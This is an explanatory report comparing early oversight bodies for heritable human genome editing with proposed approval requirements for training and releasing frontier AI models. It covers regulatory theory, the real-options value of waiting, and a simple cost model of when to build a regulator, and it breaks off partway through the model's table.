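# Setting up oversight bodies before a technology is feasible: human germline editing and frontier AI compared

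## What is an early oversight body, and how does it differ from a ban or a licence?

An early oversight body is a public body that a state creates to watch, advise on or authorise a technology before anyone can use it in practice. The usual example is heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants can inherit the change. Proposals for such a body predate CRISPR/Cas9, the technique that made precise editing practical. Parens and Knowles sketched a United States oversight body for research and medicine involving human eggs, sperm and embryos in *Reprogenetics and Public Policy* (2003), nine years before scientists described the technique.

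The practical question is whether a government should commit money, staff and legislative time to overseeing something nobody can yet do. This is hard to answer because both "oversight" and "not yet feasible" are ambiguous. "Oversight" can mean a committee, a ban or a licence, and "not yet feasible" can describe a procedure nobody knows how to perform or one that a reckless doctor could attempt tomorrow. The same question now arises for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, although capable models already exist and the worry is largely about the next ones.

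### Editing an embryo and starting a pregnancy

Most cells in the body, such as blood, skin and liver cells, are somatic. If doctors edit them, the change stays with the patient. Germline cells are eggs, sperm, the cells that produce them, and the early embryo, and changes to these can pass to children. Doctors already use somatic editing to treat sickle cell disease and other conditions. KSL pointed out in *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* that a patient helped by somatic editing can still pass on the original mutation.

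Scientists can edit an embryo without altering any future generation. They fertilise an egg in a dish, inject the editing tool and follow the embryo for a few days. The edit is passed on only if a clinician then transfers the embryo to a womb and a pregnancy follows. *Towards a Global Germline Ethics?* (2021) argues that regulators should care more about whether a change is actually inherited than whether it could be. British law takes this approach. It lets clinics implant only a defined class of "permitted embryos", which leaves room for research on the rest.

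In June 2026 the University of Cambridge announced that its scientists had disabled a gene called NANOG in human embryos to learn what the gene does. They had a research licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), the UK's fertility regulator, but transferring any of the embryos to a womb would have been illegal. They kept the embryos for at most six and a half days, then let them perish.

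### Rules and bodies

Six instruments commonly go under the name of oversight.

| Instrument | What it can find out | What it can decide | What it can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory commission | What experts, witnesses and the public choose to tell it | What to recommend | Nothing; at most, a minister must reply |
| Monitoring body | The state of the science, from published results and any reports the law requires | Whether the technology has reached a stated threshold | Nothing directly, though its finding can bring another body's powers into effect |
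| Moratorium | Nothing | Nothing case by case; the prohibition lasts until a date or condition | Penalties or loss of funding, through courts, funders or an existing regulator |
| Permanent ban | Nothing | Nothing; only new legislation lifts it | Penalties, through courts or an existing regulator |
| Licensing authority | Whatever applicants must submit, plus what inspectors see | Who may do what, and on which conditions | Refusal or withdrawal of a licence; acting without one is unlawful |
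| Pre-deployment review | How a finished product behaves under test | Whether it is fit for release | Delay or refusal, if the law grants that power; otherwise only publicity |

The moratorium and the permanent ban are rules that need no staff. The other four need staff, and an early oversight body can take any of those four forms. "Early" refers only to when the state creates the body, not to what powers it has.

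Real bodies often mix the types. In 1985, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced that it "will not at present entertain proposals for germ line alteration". This resembled a moratorium, but the committee's guidelines bound only researchers who took NIH money, and review was optional for privately funded laboratories (Walters and colleagues, 2021, *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Walters and colleagues propose a stronger advisory commission, whose advice the US health secretary could reject but would have to respond to within 180 days.

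The National Academies' *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the report of an international commission, recommended an International Scientific Advisory Panel, which is the model for monitoring. The panel would keep assessing the science and advise on whether it was ready for particular clinical uses, but it would not authorise any of them.

A moratorium with conditions for ending it needs a body to judge when they have been met. Without one, the moratorium continues by default and becomes a ban that nobody voted for. The organisers of a 2015 international summit, for example, wanted heritable editing prohibited "at present", until scientists had resolved the safety and efficacy issues and there was a consensus in favour, according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*. Walters and colleagues recognised the need for someone to judge such a consensus,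 and would have their commission set out criteria for when it is sufficient.

Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, called for a temporary moratorium because the science is moving so quickly. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, doubt that either a moratorium or binding law would achieve its aim. They would rather have researchers and clinicians work towards an "informed adaptive consensus", backed by the indirect powers that regulators already have. The case of He Jiankui counts against their proposal. In 2018, this Chinese researcher announced that he had edited embryos and that twin girls had resulted, even though scientists and clinicians broadly agreed at the time that nobody should attempt this. Professional agreement without penalties is therefore probably too weak, and the National Academies'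 commission accordingly wanted countries to consider legal penalties for unauthorised use.

Mitochondrial replacement illustrates the difference between a ban and a licence, because the United States bans it and the United Kingdom licenses it. The technique combines the nuclear DNA of a woman at risk of passing on mitochondrial disease with a donor's healthy mitochondria, the small energy-producing structures that carry some DNA of their own. Daughters born this way can pass the donor's mitochondria on to their children. In 2016, Congress adopted a budget rider that stops the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from acknowledging applications to make heritable changes. The rider was aimed at embryo editing but also covers mitochondrial replacement. The UK Parliament made the technique licensable in 2015. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) approves it case by case and continues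 to review it before issuing further licences. The HFEA therefore gathers evidence about the technique with every application, whereas the FDA cannot consider any.

Bans also rely on definitions that new science can make obsolete. Britain's 1990 embryo law defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete". Scientists then cloned Dolly the sheep without fertilisation, and Parliament had to pass another act in a hurry. "Germline" may prove as hard to define. Scientists can now turn somatic cells into stem cells and stem cells into eggs or sperm, so in theory almost any cell could become part of the germline. A licensing authority can settle such questions as they come up if its statute is loose enough. Its weakness early on is more basic, because it has no applicants until someone can use the technology.

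### Four meanings of "not yet feasible"

An early oversight body's work would depend on why the technology is not yet feasible. There might be no known method that works, or the technology might be possible only in the laboratory, possible but unsafe, or safe but not available at scale. Heritable editing has passed through some of these stages but has not reached the last.

In 2005 the Genetics and Public Policy Center's *Human Germline Genetic Modification* described germline modification as possible in animals "but not yet in humans". An oversight body set up then could have followed the animal work, held hearings and drafted criteria for a first application, though it would have had no human data to examine and nothing to inspect.

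By 2015 scientists had reported the first edits to human embryos, so an oversight body would have had laboratories to regulate. Its job would have been to license experiments, limit how long researchers may keep an embryo, and make sure that none reached a clinic. Timing matters especially for heritable editing because transferring an embryo to a womb is routine fertility medicine. Once a laboratory can edit an embryo that survives for several days, starting a pregnancy requires no further invention, and only law and conscience keep such embryos in the laboratory. He Jiankui's announcement came three years after the first reports, so a government that had waited for those reports would have had three years to draft a statute, appoint a staff and write rules.

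Heritable editing is now possible but unsafe, and evidence from 2026 shows how much that description depends on technical judgement. The original CRISPR method cuts both strands of the DNA, and early human embryos repair such cuts badly, sometimes losing a large part or all of a chromosome. Base editing, a newer method, changes a single letter and nicks only one strand. In *Efficient base editing and development in human embryos without chromosomal alterations*, Jerabek, Kim and colleagues (2026) injected a base editor as a protein into fertilised eggs. Of 77 cells they sequenced at one target gene, 61% had the edit in both copies, 23% in one copy and 16% in neither. Seven of the nine embryos they checked for uniformity were mosaic, meaning that their cells differed from one another. When the team supplied the editor as RNA instead, none of 19 embryos got past the first few cell divisions.

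Their June preprint reported no large deletions. In September, when the study appeared in *Nature*, Columbia University's *Study Shows Limits of "Precise" Gene Editing in Human Embryos* described large chromosomal deletions, though at a much lower rate than with CRISPR. Dieter Egli, who led the work, said of using the method to help carriers of disease that "it is currently not possible to do so safely". The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, had already complained that news coverage of the preprint treated "precise" as if it meant "safe". A moratorium set to expire on the first report of embryo editing without large deletions would have ended in June, based on a finding that no longer held by September.

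Even a sensible safety standard can be hard to apply. According to the Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020), the 2020 commission wanted a biopsy of each embryo to show the intended edit in every sampled cell and no unintended edits. In *Base editing reveals an essential role for NANOG in human embryogenesis*, Bower, Orsi and colleagues (2026) at Cambridge took 46 such biopsies from 12 embryos. They found both copies of the gene edited in 37% of the samples and a partial or mixed result in 48%. Encouragingly, they saw no loss of chromosomal material in the 23 biopsies they checked for it, but they caution that a biopsy takes only part of the embryo and may not represent the whole. A clean biopsy can therefore come from a mosaic embryo that would fail the standard if every cell could be examined. Somebody has to decide how much remaining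 doubt is acceptable, and this is work for a standing technical body because a legislature cannot write the answer into a ban in advance.

If editing became safe but scarce, the questions would change again, to which diseases and which parents should qualify and how long to follow the children. The 2020 commission proposed starting with serious single-gene diseases, and with couples who have no option, or only extremely poor ones, for having a genetically related child without the disease. Embryo testing gives some idea of how this would work. The HFEA keeps a list of conditions for which it permits testing, and the list had passed 600 by 2020. A body set up to oversee laboratory research, and staffed with molecular biologists and research inspectors, would be poorly suited to these decisions. It would need clinicians, a patient register and some way to deal with people who travel abroad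 for treatment.

### Training, internal use and release

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability of its time. It acquires its capabilities in a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit enormous quantities of data. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, says that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2, released four years earlier. He adds that only a few companies could afford such runs, and that each carried out one or two a year.

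When the training run ends, the company has a working model. Its staff may start using it at once to write software or help with further research, which is called internal deployment. The company may later release the model by giving outsiders access, either through a service it controls or by publishing the weights for anyone to copy.

A regulator could step in before a company trains an AI model, uses it internally or releases it. Belfield imagines rules developing at two of these points. Before training, companies would first have to notify the government of a planned run, then submit a risk assessment, and in time perhaps wait for approval, as the organisers of rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already do. A "release gate" would let regulators hold back a finished model until tests showed it was acceptably safe. Medicine has both kinds of checkpoint. In the United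 States, a company needs the FDA's permission before it first tries a gene therapy in people, and its approval before selling it.

Belfield notes that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, or even after they have deployed it. An official deciding on a training licence must therefore judge a forecast, whereas a reviewer deciding on release can test the model itself. Both checks can miss internal deployment, when the developer is already using the model after the licensed training but before the release review. An edited embryo in a Cambridge incubator, by contrast, affects nobody outside the laboratory.

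### The comparison

This report compares a body that a state creates before heritable editing is usable with a requirement that companies get approval before they train or release frontier models. The AI requirement would come when capable models are already in wide use and people expect stronger ones. Advocates of acting early make a similar argument in both cases, based on the Collingridge dilemma: early on, regulators know too little to control a technology well, and later the interests built around it make control hard. Whether the argument for early oversight of heritable editing also applies to AI depends on what "early" means for AI. A licensing authority for frontier AI would be late for one generation of models and early for the next. None of the four meanings of "not yet feasible" fits the models that people already use. They can fit only models that nobody has trained yet, and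 nobody can be sure before the training run which of the four applies.

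## Why create a body before there is anything to oversee?

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described the dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them and can still change the technology, and both are rarely true at once. In 1908, people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today the pollution is obvious, but cities and jobs depend on cars. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) restates this as a trap in which regulators fail whether they act early, because they cannot predict, or late, because the technology has become rigid.

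Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless early in a technology's life, so he recommended that governments make decisions that are easy to correct rather than try to forecast better. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it at little expense. When nobody knows what a correction would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, as Genus and Stirling (2018) explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

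Supporters of an early oversight body can claim to be following this advice. The government hires staff, gathers information and works out procedures while the technology is immature, but leaves the detailed rules until it knows more. If the technology never arrives, the government closes a small office. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly proposes that governments build up AI expertise, testing and reporting now, and hold back restrictions until the need for them is clear.

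Croy's main objection to Collingridge applies to this plan too. Flexibility costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have budgeted for monitoring it. And if the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money is wasted. Winter and Bullock answer that if AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, even a 5% chance that a measure helps is enough to justify its cost. But this argument relies on a forecast about AI, and it would be hard to make for heritable editing, whose first users would probably be a few couples with serious genetic diseases.

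Croy thinks the solution is to admit that people usually know something about a technology's effects in advance. In 1990, people could predict the effects of the electric car far better than anyone in 1908 could predict those of the petrol car. An early body therefore makes most sense when someone can already say roughly what might go wrong. Biologists can do this for heritable editing, where they know to look for lost chromosomes, unintended edits and embryos whose cells differ genetically.

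### Parson's easy and hard cases

If Collingridge was right, it is puzzling that rich countries have managed so many dangerous technologies fairly well. Edward Parson, an environmental law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tries to explain this in *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016). He treats knowledge and control as separate conditions, which need not rise or fall as a technology ages. Knowledge means understanding what the risks are, which activities cause them and how. Control combines technical competence, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. A society that is short of one can sometimes compensate with the other.

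The most common regulatory successes involve new technologies that do harm in familiar ways. A factory process may be new, but chemists already know what its smoke contains and where it goes. Regulators still tend to act late. For example, countries put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Parson argues that regulators did catch up, because growing pollution made the case for control easier to win. He adds that this works only where the environment can withstand the delay and the damage does not suddenly become irreversible.

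Nuclear power and civil aviation succeeded for a different reason. Serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, so knowledge is poor, but control is strong. There are few nuclear plants, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Engineers can therefore build in several layers of protection without knowing exactly which failure to expect. Parson gives a projected radiation death toll of zero for the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. For Chernobyl, he gives about 35 early deaths and about 4,000 expected cancer deaths, compared with 13,200 deaths from coal-fired power in the United States in 2010 alone. He accepts that nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons remain unsolved problems.

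The remaining successes that Parson describes are cases in which scientific research itself seemed to threaten catastrophe. In the early 1970s, some biologists feared that recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, could produce something dangerous that would spread. Later, people worried about experiments to make lethal flu viruses pass between mammals, and about particle colliders that a few experts thought might destroy the Earth. Nobody could calculate these risks with any confidence. But governments pay for much of this research and the scientists know one another, so a pause is fairly easy to arrange. Parson concedes that the good outcomes may have been luck.

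His hard cases also fall into three groups. In one, scientists discover that something already in wide use causes harm nobody had suspected. Examples include car exhaust, linked to Los Angeles smog in the 1950s, and the chemicals found in the 1970s to destroy the ozone layer. Scientists disagree honestly about such a discovery at first, and the threatened industries add their own arguments.

In another group, the harm depends on how people respond to the technology. Smartphones distract drivers, and cheap climate engineering might weaken the will to cut emissions. Parson also gives the example of parents enhancing their children's intelligence or strength, which could start a competition between families and deepen inequality. Regulators would then have to control the choices of many people, often with some loss of liberty.

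The last group consists of technologies that nobody can define well. The terms "nanotechnology", "synthetic biology" and "artificial intelligence" each cover a jumble of methods. Rules based on these terms apply to harmless activities, miss dangerous ones and are easy to evade. Parson says researchers easily got around clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell research.

Under this scheme, heritable editing starts as an easy case and becomes a harder one as the technology improves. In the laboratory, it resembles recombinant DNA research because few specialists do it, and funders and licensing authorities can stop them. If clinics offered it for serious single-gene diseases, regulators would have more places to watch but could still check embryos and children for known kinds of damage. If parents could use it for enhancement, it would be the case Parson describes, and laboratory rules would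 be of little use. An oversight body set up early would therefore have the most control while the public had the least to fear from the technology.

AI is harder to place because Parson lists it among the badly defined technologies, and general-purpose models also belong with the technologies whose harms depend on how people use them. Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in one respect, which is that only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a regulator has a short list of places to inspect. AI regulation lacks the other advantages of nuclear regulation. People do not agree that AI needs strict control, and no design stays in use long enough for operators to learn all its faults. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years.

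Rules restricted to frontier models still need a definition of "frontier model". California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. They would let an agency set and update the definition, because a legislature would need a new bill for each change.

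Parson goes further for his hard cases. He would let regulators impose controls before they know exactly what terms they want, then tighten or loosen them with experience, and in some areas he would even restrict research. When he wrote, hobbyists could already buy basic gene-editing kits for about $200, and he thought that once such tools had spread, a government could do little except hope.

### The case for starting early

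The most political argument for an early body is that nobody has yet organised to oppose it. *Regulation of Emerging Risks* (Wansley 2016) explains how American agencies lose this chance. Before an agency can make a rule, it has to answer public comments, estimate costs and benefits, and be ready to defend its reasoning in court. All of this takes evidence that does not exist for a new technology, so the agency waits. Meanwhile, start-ups grow, form a trade association and hire workers who will defend their jobs, and the public gets used to the product. In 1990, when about five million Americans had mobile phones, the government could probably have restricted them. Today most people would object to restrictions, even if phones proved harmful and the industry never lobbied.

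The argument holds only if opposition grows, which is usually true, and if an early body can do something about it, which is less certain. An office that only studies an industry does not stop it growing. Wansley recognises this and wants agencies to have the power to impose a temporary moratorium while they run experiments. His argument makes a much better case for a body with regulatory powers than for an advisory committee. His remedy also suits neither technology well. He warns that experiments may be impossible or unethical where the risk is catastrophic, as some people fear with AI. Experiments also take too long where harm may stay hidden for decades, as it could in the descendants of an edited child.

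Wansley also doubts whether acting early is always democratic. He sees little wrong with acting before an industry can block a justified rule, but he is more hesitant about acting before the public comes to like a technology, because this limits what later majorities can choose.

That doubt also affects the argument that people make fairer rules before they know who will gain from them. For example, a committee that discusses embryo editing before any clinic sells it has no profits from it to protect. The philosopher John Rawls used a stronger version of this idea when he asked what principles people would choose if they did not know their own place in society.

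Many people already know what they stand to gain or lose, which weakens the argument that rules are fairer when made before anyone knows this. Carriers of serious genetic diseases know that they might benefit from editing, religious opponents of embryo research know that they will object, and the leading AI companies know what a licence would cost them. The people who do not yet know that they should speak up may be those who will be affected most. Fairness is therefore a better reason for settling procedures early, such as who sits on the body and how it hears objections, than for settling which uses to allow.

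A more practical reason to start early is that expertise takes years to build. Winter and Bullock say governments need years to recruit scarce specialists, set up secure testing and design lawful powers. Companies can pay AI researchers many times a government salary, and governments hire slowly. Bullock (2026) cites the UK's AI Security Institute, which has ten times the funding of its American counterpart, as proof that cultivating talent in government is worthwhile.

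However, the institute has had real models to test from the start. A body with nothing to oversee would find it harder to attract good people and keep their skills current, and its specialists might be the wrong ones by the time the technology arrived. Legal powers, secure ways to handle confidential data and working relations with other agencies should last better than technical knowledge, and they are slow to build in an emergency.

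A single reckless first use is also a danger. He Jiankui's experiment showed that one scientist can make changes that children may carry for life and pass on. Wansley explains that people judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example, so one vivid accident may lead the public to demand permanent rules that are too strict. He imagines an early air crash that turned people against passenger flight. Careful companies cannot protect themselves from such a backlash, because the least careful one can ruin the whole field's reputation.

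A reckless scientist is the person least likely to listen to a committee, which weakens the case for creating one early. Stopping him takes penalties, which existing courts can already impose. He may also move abroad. A 2017 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, quoted by Hagemann (2017) in *The Coming Age of Genetic Modification, Part II*, warned that the American rule against reviewing heritable editing trials would drive the work to other countries, some of them without regulation. Winter and Bullock similarly doubt that restricting AI in democracies would reduce the total risk if authoritarian states carried on, and they note that powerful AI might prevent a catastrophe such as a pandemic. An early body can still add a place for colleagues to report a reckless plan, and staff who know what to do with the report.

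Finally, clear limits can protect the research that most people accept. After the 1970s pause, recombinant DNA research resumed under stricter laboratory safety rules. The Cambridge scientists who disabled the NANOG gene in human embryos had a licence, and the law clearly prohibited placing any of the embryos in a womb. Badly placed limits hold research back. When the United States restricted stem-cell research in 2001, one of the main results was that American researchers fell behind, as Chesterman (2023) recalls in *When to Regulate AI*. The benefit depends on having somebody who can grant permission and correct a badly placed limit. The British embryo law provides for this, unlike the American rule on heritable editing.

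### The critics' case

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued against early regulation for more than a decade. In *Permissionless Innovation*, a book from the Mercatus Center, he says a government that bases policy on worst cases will prevent the best cases from happening. In his view, people find out what a technology is good for by using it, so if they need permission first, they lose products and knowledge that nobody can list because they never existed.

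In a post for the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, Thierer reads the Collingridge dilemma as an implicit call to control technologies early in their development. He complains that scholars who make this call rarely explain what they would do, and he expects societies to adapt and "muddle through" as they have before. He is right about many of Collingridge's admirers, but Collingridge himself distrusted forecasts as much as Thierer does.

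Critics of early regulation can point to many past misjudgments. Chesterman mentions a British Royal Commission that studied the dangers of the motor car in 1906 and worried chiefly about dust. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, in which Congress tried to regulate home taping just before the personal computer made most of the law obsolete. Bad rules are also hard to remove, which is why an article in Lawfare, a law and security publication, calls premature regulation more damaging than continued study.

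Early rules can also block uses that legislators never considered, as the American budget rider did with mitochondrial replacement. Rules on nuclear power may have done far more harm. Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare for AI, but they think overregulation of nuclear energy probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because people went on breathing pollution from other fuels. Parson counts nuclear safety as a success, but his figures for coal support the critics' case. If strict rules kept reactors from replacing coal plants, the nuclear industry's safety record omits the resulting deaths from coal smoke.

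Requiring approval before release also attracts objections. The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that officials cannot certify a model as safe when its own developers cannot predict its failures, and that compliance costs favour large companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic over start-ups. Another article from the institute, *The Value of Waiting*, compares postponing regulation to holding a financial option.

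The critics also distrust agencies in general. Thierer has written that America had no federal internet agency during the digital revolution and needs no department of AI now, and R Street Institute's *We absolutely do not need an FDA for AI* repeats the remark. The critics fear that an agency with little to do will look for work, and that its staff may justify its existence by treating imagined harms as urgent.

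### Rules or institutions?

Most of these objections apply much more strongly to early rules than to early institutions. A statute that lists the dangers in advance fails if the forecasts behind it are poor. Poor forecasts can also mislead a body, as they did the 1906 commission, but that was a temporary inquiry. A standing commission could have shifted its attention from dust to exhaust fumes as the evidence changed. The law that creates a body should therefore avoid specifying too precisely which dangers it looks for.

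The objection about unforeseen uses applies only to bodies that can forbid something. Hagemann, for example, wanted Congress to lift its rule against heritable editing trials, but in the same article he asked it to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on new technologies from 1972 to 1995. Even the preference for "ongoing study" in Lawfare implies that somebody is doing the studying. Legislators who wait without any such body may learn little in the meantime.

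The objection about forecasts also applies to Thierer's own remedy. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), he asked Congress for a moratorium to deal with premature AI regulation. Two months later, a budget bill included a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Winter and Bullock opposed the clause because it would have closed off options on the assumption that state rules would prove harmful. By passing it, Congress would also have written into law a forecast about a technology nobody understands well, namely that no state would need to regulate AI before 2035.

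The worry that agencies will look for work counts against institutions. Winter and Bullock take it seriously, and reply that elected politicians should supervise the agency and that its early powers should be modest. They mention a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, which would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. This is a good answer to the fear of sudden overreach, but it is less convincing about slow growth, because people whose careers depend on a danger are unlikely to conclude that it has passed. Some opponents of heritable editing fear the reverse, that a body created to approve a technology will end up approving it.

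Parson acknowledges that even with disinterested staff and good forecasts, some power would move from elected legislators to experts, because regulators acting under uncertainty need room to decide what the rules cover. He considers this shift real but gradual, and worth accepting. It is easier to accept for technical questions, such as how many abnormal cells an embryo may contain, than for questions of value, such as whether parents may choose a taller child. Wansley similarly says that his experiments can settle questions of fact but not of value. An early oversight body can prepare evidence for both kinds of decision, but its expertise qualifies it to make only the technical ones.

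## When does waiting cost less than building early?

Preparing evidence before anyone needs it costs money, and some of that money is wasted if the technology arrives late or in an unexpected form. Economists have studied the same problem for firms. A firm that can build a factory this year or next should not build now just because it expects a profit, since by next year it may learn that the factory would lose money. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) pointed out that the usual rule of investing if benefits exceed costs ignores this advantage of waiting. Their simulations showed that the advantage could be large.

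The American Enterprise Institute drew on this theory when it compared postponing regulation to holding a financial option. But the theory supports waiting only under certain conditions, which an early oversight body may not meet.

### Passing a law as an investment

Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, applied the idea to legislation. A legislature spends resources now, mostly time and negotiation, and hopes for benefits later. Whether it should wait depends on how many resources the law takes to make, how much of them is lost if the law fails, how uncertain the future benefits are, and how much good the law would do in the meantime. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, sum up the result by saying that lawmakers should delay to the extent that they cannot recover the resources, the uncertainty is shrinking, the rule is becoming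 more valuable over time, and it would do little good in the short run.

Suppose a rule costs 100 to pass. Its long-run benefits will be either 180 or 60, with equal probability, and everyone will know which in a year. If the legislature acts now, it expects to gain 20, which is the average benefit of 120 minus the cost. If it waits, it will pass the rule only if the benefits are 180. That gives it an even chance of gaining 80 or nothing, for an average of 40. Waiting is therefore better unless the rule would produce at least 20 in benefits during the first year.

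The legislature would have no reason to wait if it could get its 100 back by repealing a bad rule, because it could then act at once and lose nothing. It would also have no reason to wait if nobody learned anything during the year, because waiting would only postpone the expected gain of 20.

*Towards a Theory of Policy Making* (Mittenzwei, Bullock and colleagues, 2011) argues that a law can be treated as irreversible because a government can repeal it but cannot recover what it spent on negotiating it. In the paper's model, this cost has a fixed part, for meeting at all, and a part that grows with the square of the change in policy. Doubling the change therefore quadruples the second part. If the fixed part is small, this favours creating a modest body first and adding powers later.

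Laws can be hard to repeal. Elbridge Gerry, a member of the first United States Congress, worried that the president or a single house could block the repeal of a tax law with no expiry date (Gersen 2007, *Temporary Legislation*). Levmore (2017), in *Interest groups and the durability of law*, argues that benefits a law has already granted are also difficult to take back. A licensing authority creates such benefits as soon as it grants its first licence. An office that only monitors research creates few benefits beyond its staff's salaries, so it should be easier to close.

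### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Parisi and colleagues extend their model to laws that produce information once they are in force. This weakens the case for delay, because a legislature that waits misses information the law would have produced. In the example above, if lawmakers could discover the rule's value only by passing it, they would learn nothing by waiting a year and should act now.

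The benefit of setting up an oversight body early depends partly on what it can learn before the technology is usable. It can find out which laboratories do the work, whether its reporting forms make sense and how long it takes to hire an embryologist, but not how edited children fare in middle age. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study problems like this, where nobody learns whether an activity is harmful until someone does it, and it is hard to undo. A regulator might then allow the activity and review it later, if reversing it is easy enough.

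Companies can deliberately make their actions hard to reverse. Bocconi University's summary of the research gives the example of merging companies that combine their platforms so that regulators will find it hard to separate them. If companies can do this, the regulator has more reason to act first. A clinic cannot reverse an edit in a child who has been born, and an AI company that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies. In both cases, a regulator that waits to learn from the first use cannot prevent that use.

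Companies can also encourage delay. *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, a theoretical paper, shows that a firm can get its regulator to postpone action by promising more information, which makes waiting look more valuable. An agency that depends on developers for its knowledge is easy to persuade this way, while one with its own staff can at least check whether the promised information arrives.

### Why a small office differs from a detailed rule

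*Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) finds that the more precise a rule is, the more lawmakers gain by waiting. This result supports creating an office early and waiting to set precise limits, such as how many abnormal cells an embryo may contain.

In *A Portfolio Approach to Policymaking Uncertainty*, Turk (2022) explains that the theory has always recommended that an investor either delay or, if delay is impractical, make a small investment that keeps a larger one possible. Legal scholars have used this idea to propose phased regulation, which Turk describes as "some now, maybe more later". He thinks they put too much weight on timing. Because nobody knows which rule will work, he wants governments to adopt several overlapping ones, as an investor buys many stocks. His argument suggests that a country should supplement an early oversight body, however well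 timed, with penalties and conditions on research funding.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm that can deploy AI fully, run a small pilot or wait. Waiting preserves the firm's freedom but teaches it nothing about its own organisation, while a pilot teaches it something at limited cost. An early oversight body is like a pilot. But the paper counts a step as an option only if the firm can really act on it later, has limited losses and will face a real decision. If a legislature creates a committee to avoid ever deciding, the committee is not an option in this sense, even if it costs little.

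### Who pays for a delay

These models mostly treat society as a single investor, although the costs and benefits fall on different people. *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions* (Gersen and Posner, 2007) argues that a law's timing can matter as much as its content, because it determines when the benefits arrive and therefore which private groups, citizens and officials receive them. Gersen and Posner favour timing rules partly to stop legislators from serving themselves at the public's expense.

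Today's taxpayers pay for an oversight body that is created early, perhaps for decades, and the people it protects may not have been born. Waiting saves taxpayers money and gives developers some years without supervision, but it puts at risk anyone exposed to the technology in that time. A government can therefore wait because the people who would lose by waiting have no vote.

Fagan and Levmore (2017) are wary of laws that impose burdens now and bring benefits later. They think climate policy may be a reasonable exception, because its future beneficiaries are poorly represented today and so are unlikely to be pushing costs onto others. Heritable editing fits this exception well, but AI fits it less well because many of the people an AI regulator would protect can already vote, and many also use the products.

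### A simple model of when to start

Fagan and Khan model a crisis that arrives at a random time. Acting beforehand reduces the damage, but if the crisis never comes, the government has wasted the resources it spent. They add that people prepare for a rule they expect soon, so the best time to act is earlier. However, they assume that citizens and lawmakers want the same outcome, which would not be true of a company trying to avoid a licence.

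The model below keeps the random arrival and leaves out the rest. It is an illustration made for this reference, with invented numbers.

In this model, a technology becomes usable at a random time T, with a constant rate of λ per year, so the average wait is 1/λ years. An oversight body takes L years to set up. Each year that people can use the technology without oversight costs society h, and the body costs c a year from the day the government starts setting it up. The government can start today or wait until the technology is usable. The model does not discount future costs.

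If the government waits until the technology arrives to start building the oversight body, the technology goes unsupervised for the L years the body takes to build. If the government starts today, the technology goes unsupervised only if it arrives within L years. Suppose L is 4. If the technology arrives after ten years, starting today avoids all four unsupervised years. If it arrives after one year, the body still needs three more, so starting today avoids only one. In general, starting today avoids min(T, L) unsupervised years, where T is the number of years until the technology arrives.

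To find the average saving, take any moment t between now and year L. That moment adds to the saving only if the technology has not yet arrived, which has probability e^(−λt). Adding up these probabilities gives

E[min(T, L)] = ∫₀ᴸ e^(−λt) dt = (1 − e^(−λL)) / λ

Each year saved is worth h, so the expected benefit is h(1 − e^(−λL))/λ. The extra cost is that of running the body until the technology arrives, because after that the government pays for a body in either case. This takes 1/λ years on average and costs c/λ. Building early pays when the benefit is larger than the cost, and multiplying both by λ gives

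h(1 − e^(−λL)) > c

The term in brackets is the probability that the technology arrives within L years, the time needed to set up a body. Building early is therefore better than waiting if this probability is greater than c/h. With h = 50, L = 4 and c = 2, that means a greater than 4% chance that the technology arrives within four years.

| Yearly chance rate λ | Average wait | Unsupervised years saved, out of 4 | h(1 − e^(−λL)) | Decision when c = 2 |
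|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 years | 3.92 | 1.96 | Wait |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 3.84 | 3.84 | Build |
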